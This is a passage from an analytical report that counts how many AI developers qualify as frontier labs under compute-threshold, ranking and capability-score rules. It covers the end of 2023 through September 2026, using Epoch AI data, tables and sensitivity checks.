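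Only OpenAI and Anthropic were within 12 months of the leader. Google is probably absent mainly because the ECI data has a score for the smaller Gemini 1.0 Pro but none for Ultra. Inflection has no score at all.

The 12-month count for 2023 is the least certain number in its row. It depends on the score of GPT-3.5, the highest-scoring model a year earlier, and Epoch AI's 90% interval for that score runs from 104 to 122. Only OpenAI would qualify if the score were 122, but six developers would qualify if it were 104.

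### Who counted in mid-2025

Fifteen companies met at least one rule in mid-2025:

| Developer | 10^25 | 10^26 | Factor of ten | Top five | Ten points | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Mistral | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
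| Microsoft | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Aramco, ByteDance, Huawei, Inflection, NVIDIA, Zhipu | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |

OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic counted under every rule. Google counted under every rule except the 10^26 threshold, and might have counted under that too if it had published the compute for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Six companies counted only because they had once passed 10^25 FLOP. Of these, Inflection had stopped competing for the largest training runs, and Aramco was never close to the lead. ByteDance and Huawei had no model in the ECI table, so the score rules couldn't include them however good their models were.

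DeepSeek and Alibaba, by contrast, were both within ten points of OpenAI's o3-pro, the leader at the time, but had no known training run above 10^25 FLOP. Microsoft counted only under the 12-month rule. Its Phi-4, from December 2024, scored 131.0, 16.5 points behind o3-pro but just above the record of a year earlier.

Meta only just qualifies under the factor-of-ten rule. Training Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, exactly a tenth of the new figure for GPT-4.5. Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus, at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, falls just short.

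### Who counted in September 2026

The cumulative count above 10^25 FLOP includes the twelve developers from mid-2025 and Alibaba, whose Qwen3-Max took an estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The high end of the range adds Moonshot, DeepSeek and Thinking Machines, which were all within 12 months of the leader but have no known run of that size. DeepSeek is the closest of the three, as Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 3% below the threshold. The true count could be higher than sixteen, because less prominent companies could also have crossed the threshold unnoticed.

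OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic have each trained a model with estimated compute above 10^26 FLOP. Google and Meta may have done so too, but they haven't published enough to tell. The largest known run was Grok 4, at 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP, so the factor-of-ten rule sets the cut-off at 5.0 × 10^25. OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic are above it, and Google qualifies only because Gemini 1.0 Ultra exactly meets it. Meta has no finished run on record that reaches the cut-off.

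The top-five cell is empty because the data can't support a ranking. The five largest training runs with compute figures are Grok 4, GPT-4.5, Grok-3, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, all from 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI released many models in the following year, but Epoch AI's data has no compute figures for their main ones. These gaps affect the factor-of-ten rule less, because an old run can be enough to show that a company qualifies, whereas a ranking needs figures for every large run.

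McCandlish said that labs usually keep these figures secret for competitive reasons, according to IT之家. He acknowledged that even Anthropic's limited disclosure in December hurt it competitively.

Scores are available for all the main developers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Moonshot, Google, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta were within ten points of the leader, and the 12-month window adds Zhipu and Thinking Machines. Thinking Machines, an American start-up, is the only company in the 2026 column that a score rule includes without any compute estimate that puts it at or near the compute threshold.

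OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI again count under every rule that uses a number. Anthropic had the best score but the weakest evidence of a very large training run, while xAI had the largest known run but scored 6.3 points lower.

### Why the fixed thresholds show growth

The number of developers with a model above 10^25 FLOP rose from three to twelve in 18 months. Eight of the nine new developers crossed that threshold in 2024, and Huawei crossed it in 2025. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reports that companies announced about two models a month above the threshold during 2024.

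At the end of 2023, the threshold was a fifth of the compute used in the largest training run. If it had stayed at that fraction, it would have risen to 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025, and three developers would have counted at both dates, with xAI and Anthropic replacing Google and Inflection. The count rose only because the threshold did not keep pace with the largest run.

The slower growth after mid-2025 is harder to interpret, because missing data would probably have made the documented total grow more slowly even if companies had kept crossing the threshold at the same pace.

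The count above 10^26 FLOP started at zero because nobody had trained a model that large by the end of 2023. The rise to three therefore reflects the leaders training larger models, and is weak evidence about whether anyone behind them was catching up.

Counts of developers near the largest training run changed much less. The factor-of-ten count rose from three to five and then stayed at four or five. Anthropic narrowly missed the cutoff in 2023, which could account for half of the initial rise. So far, the developer counts fit the contrast that Kumar and Manning, and Epoch AI, forecast for models.

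Part of the recent stability comes from a pause in the growth of the largest training runs. GPT-5, OpenAI's newer flagship model, took about 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, with a range of 2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, which is probably much less than GPT-4.5 took. The factor-of-ten cut-off rose only from 3.8 × 10^25 to 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP between mid-2025 and September 2026. Epoch AI expected growth in training compute to resume, because companies had kept building data centres while their training runs stayed about the same size.

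GPT-6 Astra, which came out too late for the September table, may be the start of that. Including it at its reported size would remove Google from the documented count, which would fall from four to three.

### How much of the 12-month trend is catching up

The 12-month count rose from two to nine between the end of 2023 and mid-2025, the largest proportional increase of any row that started above zero. Much of the increase came from faster progress at the top, which widened the window from 7.2 to 17.5 points.

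If the window is kept at 7.2 points, the number of developers that close to the leader rises from two at the end of 2023 to five in mid-2025: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. On this basis, three of the seven additional developers count because more developers were close to the leader, and the other four count because the window was wider.

This split depends on which width stays fixed. With the 17.5-point width at both dates, the count would have fallen from ten to nine, even though more developers were close behind the leader in mid-2025 than before.

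After mid-2025 the effect of the window reversed. The window narrowed because the record rose by 12.5 points in the year to September 2026, but the count still rose from nine to ten. With a constant window of 17.5 points, the count would have reached eleven. The small increase in the table therefore slightly understates how much developers closed the gap to the record.

The distance from the leader to each place in the ranking avoids choosing a cut-off at all. These are the gaps in ECI points, counting each developer once:

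| Place | End of 2023 | Mid-2025 | 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 5.1 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Fourth | 9.2 | 5.5 | 5.4 |
| Sixth | 9.4 | 7.9 | 6.3 |
| Eighth | 13.6 | 14.5 | 7.3 |

Every gap was smaller in September 2026 than at the end of 2023. The second, fourth and sixth developers made most of their gains by mid-2025 or steadily over the whole period. The eighth gained only later, when Meta went from 14.5 points behind to 7.3 and Moonshot released its first competitive models.

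Epoch AI suspects that developers of open-weight models have trained towards the benchmarks, which could exaggerate the narrowing. Most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese, so leaving out every Chinese developer is a rough check. Without them, the fifth-placed developer was 9.4 points behind at the end of 2023, 12.2 in mid-2025 and 7.3 in September 2026. The gap still narrows over the full period, but not steadily.

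### A steady count with different members

Six developers were within ten points of the leader at the end of 2023, and the number was also six in mid-2025. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were in both groups. By mid-2025, DeepSeek, xAI and Alibaba had replaced Mistral, 01.AI and Stability AI.

Mistral dropped out even though its best score rose from 118.0 at the end of 2023 to 135.3 in mid-2025 and 142.5 in September 2026. Over the same period, its gap to the leader grew from 8.2 points to 12.2 and then 20.0. While it was falling further behind, it joined the cumulative count of developers above 10^25 FLOP.

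The count rose from six to eight in 2026 because Meta and Moonshot joined and no developer left. But the uncertainty in Claude Fable 5's score is large enough to bring the count back to six. The individual developers' gains are clearer than the change in their number.

### Changing one setting at a time

The next table changes one setting in each row and keeps everything else the same. The original counts are in brackets.

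| Change | End of 2023 | Mid-2025 | 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of three instead of ten | 2 (3) | 3 (5) | 2 to 5 (4 or 5) |
| Six months instead of 12 | 1 (2) | 3 (9) | 5 (10) |
| Five points instead of ten | 1 (6) | 3 (6) | 2 (8) |
| Above 10^25 without speculative estimates | 3 (3) | 11 (12) | at least 11 (13 to 16) |
| Above 10^26 without speculative estimates | 0 (0) | 2 (3) | at least 2 (3 to 5) |
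| Factor of ten without speculative estimates | 3 (3) | 4 (5) | at least 4 (4 or 5) |

A factor-of-three rule counts Google and OpenAI at the end of 2023, and OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic in mid-2025. The mid-2025 result depends heavily on the revised estimates. Under the original ones, Grok-3 was slightly more than three times as large as Claude Opus 4 and seven times as large as GPT-4.5, so only xAI would have counted. By September 2026, only xAI and OpenAI have a documented run within a factor of three of Grok 4, and Anthropic's estimate is narrowly too low. The trend could be upward or downward, depending on what the companies haven't disclosed.

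The shorter time window gives much lower counts, but they also rise over time. Only OpenAI qualified at the end of 2023. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic qualified in mid-2025, and Moonshot and Alibaba had joined them by September 2026. The last increase is sensitive to the date of the count, because three of the five developers were within days of leaving the window.

Removing speculative estimates affects which developers count more than how many. The mid-2025 count above 10^25 FLOP loses only ByteDance, whose estimate is speculative in Epoch AI's underlying records. Anthropic stays in that count because of Claude 3 Opus, but it drops out of the count above 10^26 and the factor-of-ten count. The top-five count stays at four in mid-2025, but Meta replaces Anthropic.

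In 2026 the test also removes the largest run, Grok 4, because its compute figure is speculative. GPT-4.5 becomes the largest run, so the factor-of-ten cut-off falls back to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and Meta qualifies again. Anthropic doesn't qualify, even though it had the highest ECI score in September. Counting developers by compute, using only well-documented runs, would therefore produce a poor list of frontier developers.

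Even allowing for all of this, the number of developers above 10^25 FLOP clearly grew. The number within a fixed number of months of the leader also clearly grew, at least between the end of 2023 and mid-2025. Even if GPT-3.5's score were at the bottom of its interval, the 12-month count would have risen from six to nine.

OpenAI is the only company included every time a rule counts at least one developer, whatever the date or setting tested. The stricter rules give fairly similar results for mid-2025. A factor of three, a six-month window and a five-point margin each give three developers, always including OpenAI and Anthropic. The third is xAI when the rule uses compute and Google when it uses scores.

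Whether the frontier became more concentrated after mid-2025 depends on the margin used to define it. The number of developers within ten points of the leader rose from six to eight, but the number within five points fell from three to two because Google went from 1.7 points behind to 5.4. Anthropic and OpenAI had pulled away from third place, while the companies further back were getting closer to the leader.
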